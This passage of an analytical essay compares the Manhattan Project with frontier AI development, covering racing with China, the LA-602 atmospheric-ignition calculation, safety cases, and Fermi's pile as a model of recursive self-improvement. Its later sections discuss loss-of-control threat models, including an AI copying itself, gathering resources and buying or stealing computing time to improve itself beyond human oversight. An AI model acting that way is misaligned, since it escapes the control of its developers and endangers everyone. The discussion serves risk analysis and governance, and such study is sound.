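Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to support the project on the evidence they had, but his rule would have stopped them, because in 1940 nobody could be highly confident of anything about the German project. Frisch and Peierls had explained why waiting for proof might be fatal. The rule is more persuasive for the years after 1942. By then the Allies had the means to investigate and a much better idea of how large a bomb project had to be, so they could have looked harder for a German one. They could also have decided in advance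 what evidence would make them reconsider. They made no such decision, and a programme that began as a precaution employed more than a hundred thousand people by the time its original purpose disappeared.

### Careful developers and the race with China

Some founders of AI companies give a reason like Szilard's for building a technology they fear. In a May 2015 email that later became public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier.

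Politicians apply the same reasoning to China. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a new Manhattan Project aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AI as capable as people. In late September 2026, days after his government had agreed to hold talks on AI with China, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*.

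Frisch and Peierls wrote in the middle of a war. Frisch later said he had not dropped the idea because of the war, since some German scientist had very probably thought of it too. The United States and China are not at war. When the US Department of Energy called for a "new Manhattan Project" for AI, Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* replied that nobody today can hide behind the pretext of a world war. Peace weakens the case for racing because the two governments can negotiate, which Britain and Germany could not do in 1940. It doesn't remove the case, since countries can fear each other's weapons in peacetime, as the missile gap showed. Peace is worse in one respect, because the race with Germany had an end, even if the project outlasted it, while nobody can say what event would end a race with China.

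China's progress in AI is also much easier to see than Germany's work on the bomb was. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can test the models. A very large training effort needs a very large data centre, which is hard to hide. Belfield suggests watching where the computing power is, what governments spend, and whether leading researchers stop publishing. A halt in publishing revealed the American bomb project to the Soviet Union.

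Such evidence leaves little doubt that companies in both countries are competing. It is weaker evidence that the Chinese government is rushing to build superintelligence, as the commission's proposal assumes. Outsiders cannot see a model that a company keeps to itself, or find out what a government intends to do with it. Belfield worried in 2022 that a mistaken fear of this kind would lead to a government sprint costing about $84 billion a year. American technology companies now spend several times that on construction without a government sprint, so they would probably keep racing each other even if someone proved that the Chinese government was not trying to build superintelligence first.

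The most important difference between the two races is what the winner gets. Apart from the fear that it might ignite the atmosphere, an American bomb did not endanger Americans the way a German one would have. It could also deter Germany from using a bomb of its own, whichever country finished first. If developers cannot control advanced AI, it will be dangerous wherever they build it, and a second such system would not protect anyone from the first.

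The founders' argument can survive this if a careful developer is less likely to lose control than a careless one. But a race may make everyone less careful. Suppose that the chance of losing control is 10 per cent if the careful developer gets there first and 30 per cent if the careless one does. (These numbers are invented.) The careful developer can stay out, in which case the careless one is certain to build the technology, or it can join and have an even chance of winning:

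| What the careful developer does | Risk if it wins | Risk if the careless one wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | – | 30% | 30% |
| Joins, and nobody hurries | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Joins, and haste adds 5 points to both risks | 15% | 35% | 25% |
| Joins, and haste adds 15 points to both risks | 25% | 45% | 35% |

More generally, let *p* be the careful developer's chance of winning, *c* its risk, *r* the careless developer's risk, and *h* the risk that haste adds. Joining lowers the overall risk only if

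h < p(r − c)

In the example, joining helps as long as haste adds less than 10 percentage points. The founders' case is therefore not absurd, but it depends on two conditions they are badly placed to judge. They must be considerably more careful than their rivals, which any founder would want to believe, and their entry must not speed up the others much. If *r* and *c* are equal, joining can only do harm.

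Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a related case about governments in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence look necessary also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China would have a reason to attack an American project before it was finished. A hurried project would be more likely to lose control of its system, and a successful one could give the people in charge enough power to threaten democracy at home. They conclude that the United States and China would both do better to hold back, if each could trust the other to do the same.

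Someone who expects AI to be less decisive than this can reject their conclusion, but also has much less reason to want a Manhattan Project, because coming second would be a setback rather than a catastrophe. The harder case is a government that believes superintelligence would be decisive and doesn't trust its rival to hold back. That government is in much the same position as Frisch and Peierls in 1940, except that building superintelligence first may not protect it.

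The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for supporters of racing who argue that a country with a clear lead could slow down near the end and spend the time on safety. By the end of 1944, the project's leaders had strong evidence that Germany was no longer a rival, but they did not slow down.

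## Calculating whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered about eight physicists at Berkeley to study a bomb powered by fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. They proposed using the heat of an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite a large vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse too, and if each fusion heated its surroundings enough to cause more, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hydrogen in the sea might burn the same way. This feared spread of fusion through the air or the sea is known as atmospheric ignition. Arthur Compton, who was already afraid of a German bomb, heard about the danger that summer and thought it worse than losing the race.

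Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to talk in private with Compton, who was on holiday by a lake. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the visit to July 1943, but Bethe and Ord put it in 1942. Compton later wrote that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. But Ord points out that a secret German test could also have ignited the air, so giving up the American bomb would not have removed the danger.

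Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the Sun, checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said he had found it "incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Bethe thought Teller's calculation had included unjustified assumptions, but he credited Teller with assigning Emil Konopinski, a very good calculator, to study the problem thoroughly at Los Alamos. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the physicists had to rely on theory because they had no experimental data on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

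Just before the Trinity test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Bethe took this as a joke to relieve the tension. He worried instead that a part he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle. But when the flash came, much brighter and longer than expected, James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, thought for a moment that the air had caught fire.

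### The energy balance in LA-602

The fullest version of the argument is LA-602, a report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote at Los Alamos in August 1946, a year after Trinity. Their reasoning before the test was probably similar, but an earlier report by Konopinski and Teller, from 1943, is not public. According to LA-602, the fire would have to spread like this:

1. The bomb makes nitrogen nuclei move so fast that some of them collide in spite of their electrical repulsion, and fuse.
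2. The products, usually a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, fly apart with up to 17.7 MeV of energy.
3. They hit other nitrogen nuclei, which then move fast enough to fuse as well.

The nuclei also share their energy with electrons, and a fast electron gives off X-rays whenever a nucleus bends its path. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away. The fire can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than radiation removes it. The three physicists put this as a "safety factor":

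safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

A factor below 1 would mean the fire could grow. A larger ball of hot air would trap some of the X-rays, but this wouldn't keep the fire going, because fusion could not supply nearly enough energy to fill the ball with radiation at that temperature.

Since they had no measurements, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV and that nuclei fused whenever they touched. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that slow nuclei fused too, although these nearly always repel each other before they touch.

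The safety factor depends on the temperature. Physicists often state very high temperatures as energies, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion kelvin. Yiu (2020), in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, gives the ratio in the first row, and the second comes from LA-602 itself:

| Temperature | Safety factor |
|---|---|
| 11 billion kelvin (about 1 MeV) | About 1,000 |
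| Just over 116 billion kelvin (10 MeV) | About 1.6 |

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called this fall in the safety factor the "only disquieting feature" of their result. But a real bomb briefly reaches tens of millions of degrees, at most a hundredth of the temperature in the first row. Nitrogen hardly fuses at that temperature.

A bomb would also have to heat a very large volume of air. The helium nuclei travel about 57 metres before giving up their energy, so they would escape from a smaller ball without heating it much. A rough calculation with the report's figures shows how large a bomb this would take:

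- A ball of air with a radius of 57 metres contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei.
- At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus has 15 MeV of energy on average, which makes 6 × 10³² MeV in all.
- Splitting a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so heating the nuclei takes as much energy as 1.2 million kilograms.
- At most 1 per cent of a bomb's energy would go into heating the air in this way, which raises the requirement to 120 million kilograms.

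The bombs of 1945 each split about one kilogram.

Hydrogen bombs could be more dangerous because they turn less of their energy into radiation. But a ball of air large enough to burn would also cool because fast electrons lose energy to the light they collide with, which is the reverse of an effect Compton had discovered. The three physicists calculated that this cooling would stop the burning within a few hundred metres. Wiescher and Langanke quote the report's summary as a warning that bigger bombs might still ignite the air. They leave out the next sentence, in which the physicists conclude that this cooling would make a chain reaction in air impossible even then.

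Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning". They also warned that even a fire that went out after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They thought further work was "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and experiments were lacking.

Other physicists later did that work. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the data. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the sea would take twenty times as much deuterium as it contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever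 exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, was about 50 megatons. These results are much better evidence for the calculation in LA-602 than the fact that the Trinity test did not ignite the atmosphere, since nobody would have survived to record it if it had.

### Where "three in a million" came from

LA-602 gives ratios of energy and no probabilities, but popular accounts often say that the physicists put the chance of disaster at three in a million. The figure began as the limit of the risk Compton would accept, as reported by the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him for The American Weekly in 1959. In a passage that Yiu quotes, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation put it slightly lower.

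In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated Buck's figure of three in a million in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as the calculated probability. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. Horgan and dev.ua, a Ukrainian news site, have since misstated the figure as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's, which makes the physicists look more careful than Buck's version did.

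Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The figure comes from one article, written fourteen years after Trinity. Bethe said that Compton had never seen the calculations the figure was supposed to summarise, either Bethe's own or Konopinski's better ones. Compton may well have named a limit, but no known calculation produced a probability to compare with it. An energy balance could not produce one without a further judgement about how far to trust the balance.

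Germany did not give up its bomb for fear of a runaway chain reaction, though Albert Speer's memoirs can be misread that way. Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that he asked Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could be kept under control with absolute certainty, and got no final answer. He added that Hitler was not delighted by the thought of ruling an Earth turned into a glowing star.

### When the calculation might be wrong

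Bethe was right that air either can burn or cannot. But in 1945 the physicists also had to judge how likely they were to have made a mistake, and that is a matter of probabilities. Their own wording suggests as much. After the war, according to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", which is weaker than what he wrote thirty years later. In October 1945 Teller assured Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from what they knew. (He was keen to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it sound safe by comparison.)

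Ord is glad that the physicists took Teller's worry seriously, but he criticises how they checked it. Wartime secrecy ruled out the external review that an ordinary academic paper would get. The people checking the calculation also wanted the bomb to go ahead, which made them more likely to accept a reassuring answer. He doubts that a handful of scientists from one country had the right to decide for everyone else that they had checked enough.

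Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied high pressures, objected from outside the project, but only after the war. In March 1946 he heard that the navy was going to test a bomb underwater and worried that it might set off fusion in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote that, to an outsider, the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a disaster looked very weak. Somebody forwarded his letter to General Groves, and there is no clear sign that it changed anything. Bridgman's main fear was that the public would suppress science if scientists looked careless. Still, his letter shows that an outside reviewer can raise the question of the standard of proof when insiders are focused on whether nitrogen would ignite.

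Ord's example of how such a calculation can go wrong is Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954. The bomb's main fuel was lithium, which comes in two isotopes. The designers at Los Alamos thought only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion, so they removed much of the lithium-7 and predicted 5 megatons. The remaining lithium-7 released more energy than the lithium-6. The bomb was three times as powerful as predicted and contaminated a much larger area than planned. By then the physicists understood fusion better than in 1945 and had spent much longer on the calculation. Ord argues that before risking the whole world, people should demand less than a 1 per cent chance of a major error in the calculation, and he doubts that the wartime physicists could have met that standard.

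Even 1 per cent is a great deal if the calculated risk is tiny. Let *r* be the risk according to the calculation, *e* the chance that the calculation is seriously wrong, and *q* the chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then

(1 − e) × r + e × q

Suppose the calculation gives one in a billion and has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong:

| Chance of disaster if the calculation is wrong (q) | Overall risk |
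|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91 million |

In every row, nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. Even in the last row, the overall risk is eleven times the calculated figure. If the physicists recalculated and got one in a trillion, the overall risk in the first two rows would barely change. To reduce the risk, they would have to make a mistake less likely.

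Ord suggests two ways to do that. One is to have a separate group of physicists analyse the problem, to see whether they reach the same reasons for thinking it safe. If each group has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. But people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. If half of each group's chance of error comes from a shared assumption, like the one everybody at Los Alamos made about lithium-7, a second group only cuts the chance of error from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. The other is to have a "red team" whose job is to make the strongest case against going ahead. A red team is better suited to catching a shared assumption, because its members get credit for questioning it.

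### How similar was Castle Bravo?

Ord's critics can reply that the ignition calculation was much easier to get right. The Castle Bravo designers were trying to predict the exact behaviour of a complicated device. For Trinity, the physicists only had to show that energy loss would exceed energy production, and they could give every uncertain number a value that made ignition more likely. David Hawkins, the Manhattan Project's official historian, wrote in 1947 that loss would exceed production at any temperature "by a reasonable factor". The result depended mainly on the electrical repulsion between nuclei, which was among the best understood phenomena in physics.

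An error like Castle Bravo's would have made little difference at Trinity. If fusion had released three times as much energy as the physicists thought, a safety factor of 1,000 would have fallen to about 330. At a temperature of 10 MeV, the factor would have fallen from 1.6 to about 0.5, low enough for a fire to grow, but no bomb could come close to heating enough air to that temperature.

Large margins protect against wrong numbers, but they help less if physicists have overlooked a whole process, as happened with lithium-7. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did look for other processes. They considered the rarer isotope nitrogen-15, collisions between nitrogen and the products of earlier reactions, and clouds of steam above the sea that might add hydrogen to the air. Their remark about a "less simple mode of burning" concerned whatever might be left. In 1942 the Berkeley group had also wrongly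 expected that an atomic bomb would easily ignite liquid deuterium, which proved very difficult. That mistake is a reason to trust the group's calculations less, but it also means that fusion was harder to start than the group believed, which made ignition of the atmosphere less likely.

Castle Bravo is also a single famous error, and like Rutherford's remark about moonshine, it is little evidence of how often such errors happen. The chance that the physicists' answer at Trinity was wrong was therefore probably much lower than 1 per cent. Ord's complaint about how they reached it is still valid, because in 1945 nobody outside the project could check whether the margins were as large as the physicists believed.

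### Putting a number on loss of control

Teller and Bethe agreed about what would have to happen in the air for a fire to spread, so Bethe could point to the assumptions that were wrong, and Teller soon changed his mind. Nobody has an agreed list of conditions for losing control of an AI system. Loss of control depends on what a future system can do, what it pursues and whether its developers would notice in time, and researchers can't yet measure these things well enough to put them in an equation.

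Their estimates differ widely as a result. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, 20 per cent or sometimes far higher. These figures became widely known in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, posted about his resignation. Superforecasters are more optimistic than AI experts, according to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* Both groups are relying on judgement, so neither has a calculation in which the other could find an error.

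In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, called on AI companies to calculate the danger of all-powerful systems before releasing them, as he believed Compton had done for the bomb. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports this call and his own calculation of a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. In a paper with three of his students, he proposed calling the probability of losing control the "Compton constant". The name is unfortunate, because Compton probably never calculated such a probability and had not seen the calculations others had done.

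The obvious objection to a Compton constant is that it would be guesswork. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company calculates a one in a million chance of losing control of its next model. If there is a 20 per cent chance that its analysis is seriously wrong, and a 10 per cent chance of losing control if so, the overall risk is about 2 per cent, or 20,000 times the calculated figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the guesses of 20 and 10 per cent. No such calculation today could come close to demonstrating that a system meets Stuart Russell's standard for the risk of extinction, which works out at between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year.

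Tegmark's 90 per cent is just as uncertain, but it doesn't have to be accurate to matter. If his calculation has only a one in ten chance of being sound, and there is no danger otherwise, the risk is still 9 per cent. An argument that a technology is dangerous therefore needs only a reasonable chance of being right to justify precautions, whereas an argument that it is safe must almost certainly be right before anyone should risk the world on it. Not every alarming calculation deserves to be given a one in ten chance of being right. Bethe gave Teller's first version far less, and he had found specific faults in it.

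A company could also publish its reasoning instead of a single number. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. Critics can attack each step separately, as Bethe did with Teller's assumptions. But before a training run, the evidence has to come from earlier and weaker models. The physicists of 1942 had an easier task in this respect, because they were asking about air, which would behave the same way after they had built the bomb.

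Anthropic rated the risks of its own models in 2026. Companies can base such ratings on tests, which the physicists did not have for nitrogen until the 1950s, but a test shows only what a model did under the conditions of the test. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and said more research was needed. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also called for more research, after showing that a bomb would have to be about a hundred million times more powerful to ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could say how much more capable than GPT-4 a model would have to be to copy itself and gather resources.

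Ord's criticism of Los Alamos also applies to a company that writes its own safety case. The company holds the evidence and earns money if it concludes that the training run is safe. Its staff would suffer in a catastrophe too, but the same was true of the physicists at Trinity, and Ord still thought them open to wishful thinking. Some companies have promised to let in outside evaluators. Those evaluators will need to see the tests that went badly as well as the finished argument, and they will need time before the run begins to look for mistaken assumptions like the one about lithium-7. A company could also assign some of its own researchers to write the best case against the run, and publish it with the safety case.

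## The chain reaction as a model of self-improving AI

Bethe asked in 1942 whether air, once ignited, would keep burning. People who study recursive self-improvement ask whether AI research could sustain itself in a similar way. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine far better than any person at intellectual work could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

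The nuclear comparison adds a threshold to Good's idea. Fermi's team built the first reactor one layer at a time, and with each layer the neutron count rose a little and then leveled off. Once k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, passed 1, the count kept rising. Developers might likewise improve their AI systems in modest steps, getting slightly more help from them each time, until progress became self-sustaining.

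### Fermi's pile

The reactor was a pile of 45,000 graphite blocks and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. High school dropouts waiting for the draft stacked the blocks. General Groves had ordered a building for the experiment outside Chicago, but construction fell behind, so Compton went ahead in the middle of the city. He didn't ask the university's president, who would have had to refuse. The pile had no concrete containment building, and one of its control rods was a wooden plank with a sheet of neutron-absorbing cadmium nailed to it.

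A few uranium nuclei split spontaneously, so a pile always contains some stray neutrons. Below the threshold, each one starts a chain that lasts longer the closer k is to 1. The average number of neutrons in a chain is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

| k | Neutrons per chain, on average |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

One divided by the neutron count falls towards zero as k approaches 1, so a physicist can plot it as the pile grows and estimate which layer will bring it to zero. The count itself rose and levelled off repeatedly, so someone who watched only the count might have expected it to level off after the next rise too.

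*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recounts that Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction between layers 56 and 57. His team therefore put cadmium rods in before finishing layer 57. On 2 December 1942 they drew a rod out six inches at a time, and each time the neutron count rose and levelled off. At 3.25 in the afternoon Fermi asked for another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

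### Why the count took two minutes to double

At the end k was 1.0006. The number of generations needed for the count to double is

ln 2 / ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,155

Since the doubling took about 120 seconds, each generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. That is surprisingly long, because a neutron in a graphite reactor typically survives only about a thousandth of a second before a nucleus absorbs it.

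The delayed neutrons explain the difference. About six neutrons in every thousand come from the fragments of a split nucleus, some 13 seconds after the fission on average. The other 994 come out at once, and physicists call them prompt neutrons. Six delays of 13 seconds add up to 78 seconds, which raises the average for all thousand neutrons by nearly 0.08 seconds. If every neutron had been prompt, the pile would have been much harder to control:

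| At k = 1.0006 | Average generation | Doubling time | Time to grow 16,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| With delayed neutrons | 0.1 seconds | 2 minutes | 28 minutes |
| If all neutrons were prompt | 0.001 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 16 seconds |

Yudkowsky writes that without delayed neutrons the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, but that would require neutron generations about ten times shorter than is usual in graphite. Even with the usual generation length, the reaction would have doubled every 1.2 seconds, leaving a person moving a rod by hand very little time to react.

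The few delayed neutrons controlled how fast the reaction grew because the prompt neutrons could not sustain it by themselves. Counting only prompt neutrons, k was 0.9946, so a chain died out after about 185 neutrons. Each chain produced an average of 1.1 delayed neutrons, and each of those started another chain, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived.

This holds as long as k stays below about 1.006. Above that, prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction, and the pile is "prompt critical". The If Anyone Builds It website describes this margin as the difference between a useful reactor and one that explodes. The explosion would have been far weaker than the one at Hiroshima, but it could have contaminated much of Chicago. Fermi knew how wide the margin was and used only about a tenth of it.

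### What Yudkowsky took from the pile

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky uses the pile to pose a question about what he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. If an AI uses its intelligence to improve itself, how much further improvement does the first improvement make possible? He sketches three answers. He says in a footnote that he intends no argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

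In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. An AI that spends *w* units of work on improving itself gains only the logarithm of *w*. If *w* is 1,000, the gain is 6.908. If the AI adds that gain to the original work and tries again, it gains 6.915, and a third attempt gains almost exactly the same. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI systems gradually do more of the world's work, and growth speeds up slowly enough that people have some chance to react. In the "intelligence explosion", the AI is prompt critical. It rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing computers, so it can improve without waiting for a new chip factory.

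Yudkowsky's case for an intelligence explosion starts from human evolution, which took no longer to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans than from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*. If intelligence were getting exponentially harder to improve, the later step should have taken far longer. He admits this argument is incredibly oversimplified. It also draws on how natural selection changed brains, which is weak evidence of how quickly a company can find better ways to train software.

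The Decoder reports that Anthropic sketched three similar futures in 2026. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, AI makes companies far more productive while people still choose the direction. In the third, AI improves itself without them. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because its curves show no sign of flattening. But a smooth curve is weak evidence about a threshold, since nobody could use the neutron count to locate the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction unless they also knew the physics.

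By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were using the pile mainly to illustrate the importance of understanding. On their website, they list the safety measures that Fermi's experiment lacked and argue that the pile was safe because he understood it. He already knew about delayed neutrons, so he did not have to discover them by pulling the control rod out too far. They say that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well, and that Fermi could still have been wrong, as the designers of Castle Bravo were.

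They also invent a conversation in which one speaker dismisses the danger because scientists cannot agree where the threshold is, and the other replies that the disagreement should worry him more. The reply is a good one if everyone accepts that a threshold exists. With AI, researchers also disagree about whether there is one, and in Yudkowsky's own fizzle case, AI never reaches it.

### An estimate of k for AI research

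The nearest thing to a measurement of k comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They study a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers to find better algorithms. They measure algorithms by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability, so that halving the computing power doubles the efficiency. Their model works like this:

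1. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, by about 0.065 points.
2. Each extra point makes research more productive by some percentage, which nobody has measured directly.
3. Research effort and efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year, so 1 per cent more effort should lead to about 1 per cent more efficiency.

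The gain sustains itself if it leads to another gain at least as large. For that to happen, 0.065 points must raise research productivity by 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual equivalent of k by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since said in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Each 1 per cent gain in efficiency therefore leads to a further gain of about 0.6 per cent, so the equivalent of k is about 0.6.

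Below the threshold, AI would keep improving because people would go on doing research, whereas a chain of neutrons dies out. If the number of researchers and chips stayed the same, efficiency would keep improving, but at a falling percentage rate. Companies are adding both, and the feedback multiplies the effect. By the same formula as for the pile, a loop of strength 0.6 would eventually multiply it by 2.5, and one of strength 0.9 would multiply it by ten. AI progress could therefore speed up dramatically without ever sustaining itself. Above the threshold, the number of neutrons in a pile doubles at regular intervals, but the growth rate of AI would itself keep rising.

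The figure of 0.6 is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate, and they cite a survey of technical workers who reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would double the return on research. Putting these figures into their formula gives very different answers:

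| Yearly gain in efficiency | AI makes researchers 2 times as productive | AI makes researchers 4 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The loop comes out above 1 only with the most generous pair of figures. Even that result may be too high, because research also needs chips, so quadrupling researchers' productivity does not quadruple research output. On the other hand, 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each extra point is probably growing. Fermi could distinguish 1.0006 from 1, but nobody can yet say with confidence whether the equivalent figure for AI is nearer to 0.3 or to 1.2.

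### What could weaken the loop

In Fermi's pile, the multiplication factor k depended on the arrangement of the bricks and control rods, which the neutrons did not change. In AI research, by contrast, every advance changes the conditions for the next one. It makes the AI a better researcher, but it also leaves one fewer idea to find. Economists have found that ideas get harder to find in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress takes more and more researchers.

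Some stages of the work may also be hard to automate. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. Training then costs about half as much, and further improvements to that process can barely reduce the cost further. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts," in which progress accelerates and then is held up by whatever AI cannot yet do. Something similar has happened at Anthropic, where Claude writes code so quickly that the engineers who review it have become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

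Chips could be a tighter limit than people. Researchers test most ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than on training the final models. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in very large training runs, so a company that stopped adding chips would gain less and less from such improvements. High-quality data might also run short, although AI could help produce it.

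The effect of these limits depends on whether extra researchers can make up for missing chips. Chips will matter less if a thousand AI researchers can choose experiments so well that they need to run only a tenth as many, but adding researchers will achieve little if they mostly wait for the same machines. Economists have tried to settle this with data from AI companies, but their results were inconclusive.

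### How long is a generation?

The pile was manageable because its generations were slow. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that writers on AI have neglected the equivalent generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. In some mathematical models, AI capabilities become infinite on a particular date. Ord shows that this cannot happen unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If each generation takes at least a week, for example, a year contains at most 52, and 52 finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one. But 52 generations would still bring an enormous change if each were twice as capable as the last.

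AI research has fast and slow loops, much as a pile has prompt and delayed neutrons. A company can adopt a more efficient way of running its models almost immediately, while a better training method takes effect only in the next training run. In the slowest loop, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips, data centres and eventually chip factories. Cunningham and colleagues left this loop out of their estimate, partly because it takes longer.

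Including the revenue could push the total above 1 while the software loop was still below it. AI progress would then sustain itself, but only as fast as companies could build. This would be like running Fermi's pile between 1 and 1.006, and governments might have years to respond. If the software loop alone passed 1, AI would be prompt critical in Yudkowsky's sense. Fermi knew how far apart the two thresholds were because others had discovered and measured delayed neutrons. The gap for AI might be much wider than 0.6 per cent, since much of the progress so far has come from adding chips, but nobody has measured it.

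### What the companies report

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that Anthropic's AI systems did 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Anthropic published the figure in September. It describes this as work that Claude "leads", and noted that it used its own models to make the ratings.

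The increase is striking, but Claude's share of the work doesn't measure k. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74 per cent, or smaller if people must spend time checking its work.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement, a skill many researchers expected to be hard to automate. The company compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its human researchers. Models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This is more relevant to the loop than the amount of code Claude writes, because good decisions reduce the number of experiments needed, and therefore the number of chips. But Anthropic was assessing its own product.

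Outsiders can do little to check how much AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public tests cannot show this and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Economists could use those figures to narrow the range between 0.3 and 1.2 considerably.

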